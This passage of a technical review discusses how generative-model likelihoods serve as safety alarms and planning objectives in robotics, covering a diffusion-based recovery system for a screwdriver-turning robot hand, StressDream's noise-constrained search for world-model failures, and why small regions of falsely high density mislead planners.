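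A filter that uses only the latent state cannot distinguish a safe scene from an unsafe one if the encoder maps both to the same state. Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels in a visual navigation task. With a separate encoder trained only on those labels, the filter rejected the fewest safe actions and the planner reached the most goals.

### Likelihood as an alarm and as a goal

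Kumar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation*, compare the two uses directly. Their robot hand turns a screwdriver while random forces disturb it. A diffusion model trained on normal runs generates several continuations from the current state, and the robot starts a recovery if their average estimated likelihood is too low.

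To choose a recovery target, the system starts generating a trajectory conditioned on the current state, then drops that condition partway through. This moves the trajectory's first state toward familiar states while keeping it close to the robot's current state. A separate planner then works out how to reach the target under explicit contact and force constraints.

Another version used the same alarm, but its planner just searched for actions that raised the likelihood. This version dropped the screwdriver in 96.1% of simulated recoveries, compared with 16.8% for the full system. On the real robot, the rates were 100% and 36.8%.

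The alternative returned to a state the model considered familiar in only 3.9% of recoveries, so the planner mostly failed to raise the likelihood, rather than exploiting falsely high likelihoods. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the likelihood changes too irregularly for a planner that tries random actions. The planner alone doesn't explain the failure, since the same planner dropped the screwdriver in only 27.3% of recoveries when it minimized a learned estimate of risk. Evidently, a likelihood can be good enough to trigger a recovery without being useful for planning one.

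### Keeping optimized noise typical

*StressDream* constrains an optimizer more successfully. It searches for failures that a robot's planned actions could plausibly cause, such as spilling coffee beans. A vision-language model scores whether a video generated by a world model shows the failure, and the optimizer adjusts the world model's initial noise to raise that score.

The driving model's noise has 921,600 values, so its samples lie about 960 from the origin, and this distance has a standard deviation of only 0.7. The first of three penalties keeps the noise near that distance. The second shuffles the values, divides them into blocks and penalizes correlations between positions in a block, which would rule out the point with every value equal to 1.02. The third penalizes an uneven power spectrum, which reveals repeating patterns.

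In a simulation with known dynamics, removing the penalties made the method predict failures that could not happen. Removing them from the driving model reduced video quality and made the videos match the requested event less closely. On recorded manipulation failures, videos generated from random noise predicted 54% of the failures, compared with 94% for the full method. Giving less weight to risky demonstrations when fine-tuning a robot policy raised its success rate from 39% to 71%.

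StressDream has an advantage over the other methods here because its noise distribution is known exactly, so there is no density to estimate. But typical noise only makes a video plausible under the world model. A version of the world model that had never trained on collisions could not produce them even when steered, so a failure missing from the videos may still happen. The optimizer can also raise the vision-language model's score without meaningfully changing the video.

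### Which errors matter more under optimization

Some weaknesses of likelihood matter less in planning than in monitoring. If a model assigns too low a density to a normal action, a monitor raises a false alarm, but a planner can often choose another action. Density and probability mass also differ less in low dimensions. Six values can describe a small movement of a robot's gripper, and in a six-dimensional Gaussian about 4% of samples lie within half the usual distance of the center, compared with practically none in 3,072 dimensions. Finally, a planner that uses the density of actions given the current state compares actions in the same scene, so the simplicity of the image does not favor any of them.

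Small regions of falsely high density matter much more. If such a region makes up a millionth of the possible actions, a planner that tries 1,000 random candidates at each of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of trying an action from it, and will choose that action if its estimated value is high enough. The region would barely change a detector's AUROC. Image models have errors of this kind, and searching for the images they assign the highest density has turned up blank images and cartoons that ordinary sampling never produced. A robot that chose its movements to maximize the likelihood of its future camera images might learn to face a blank wall.
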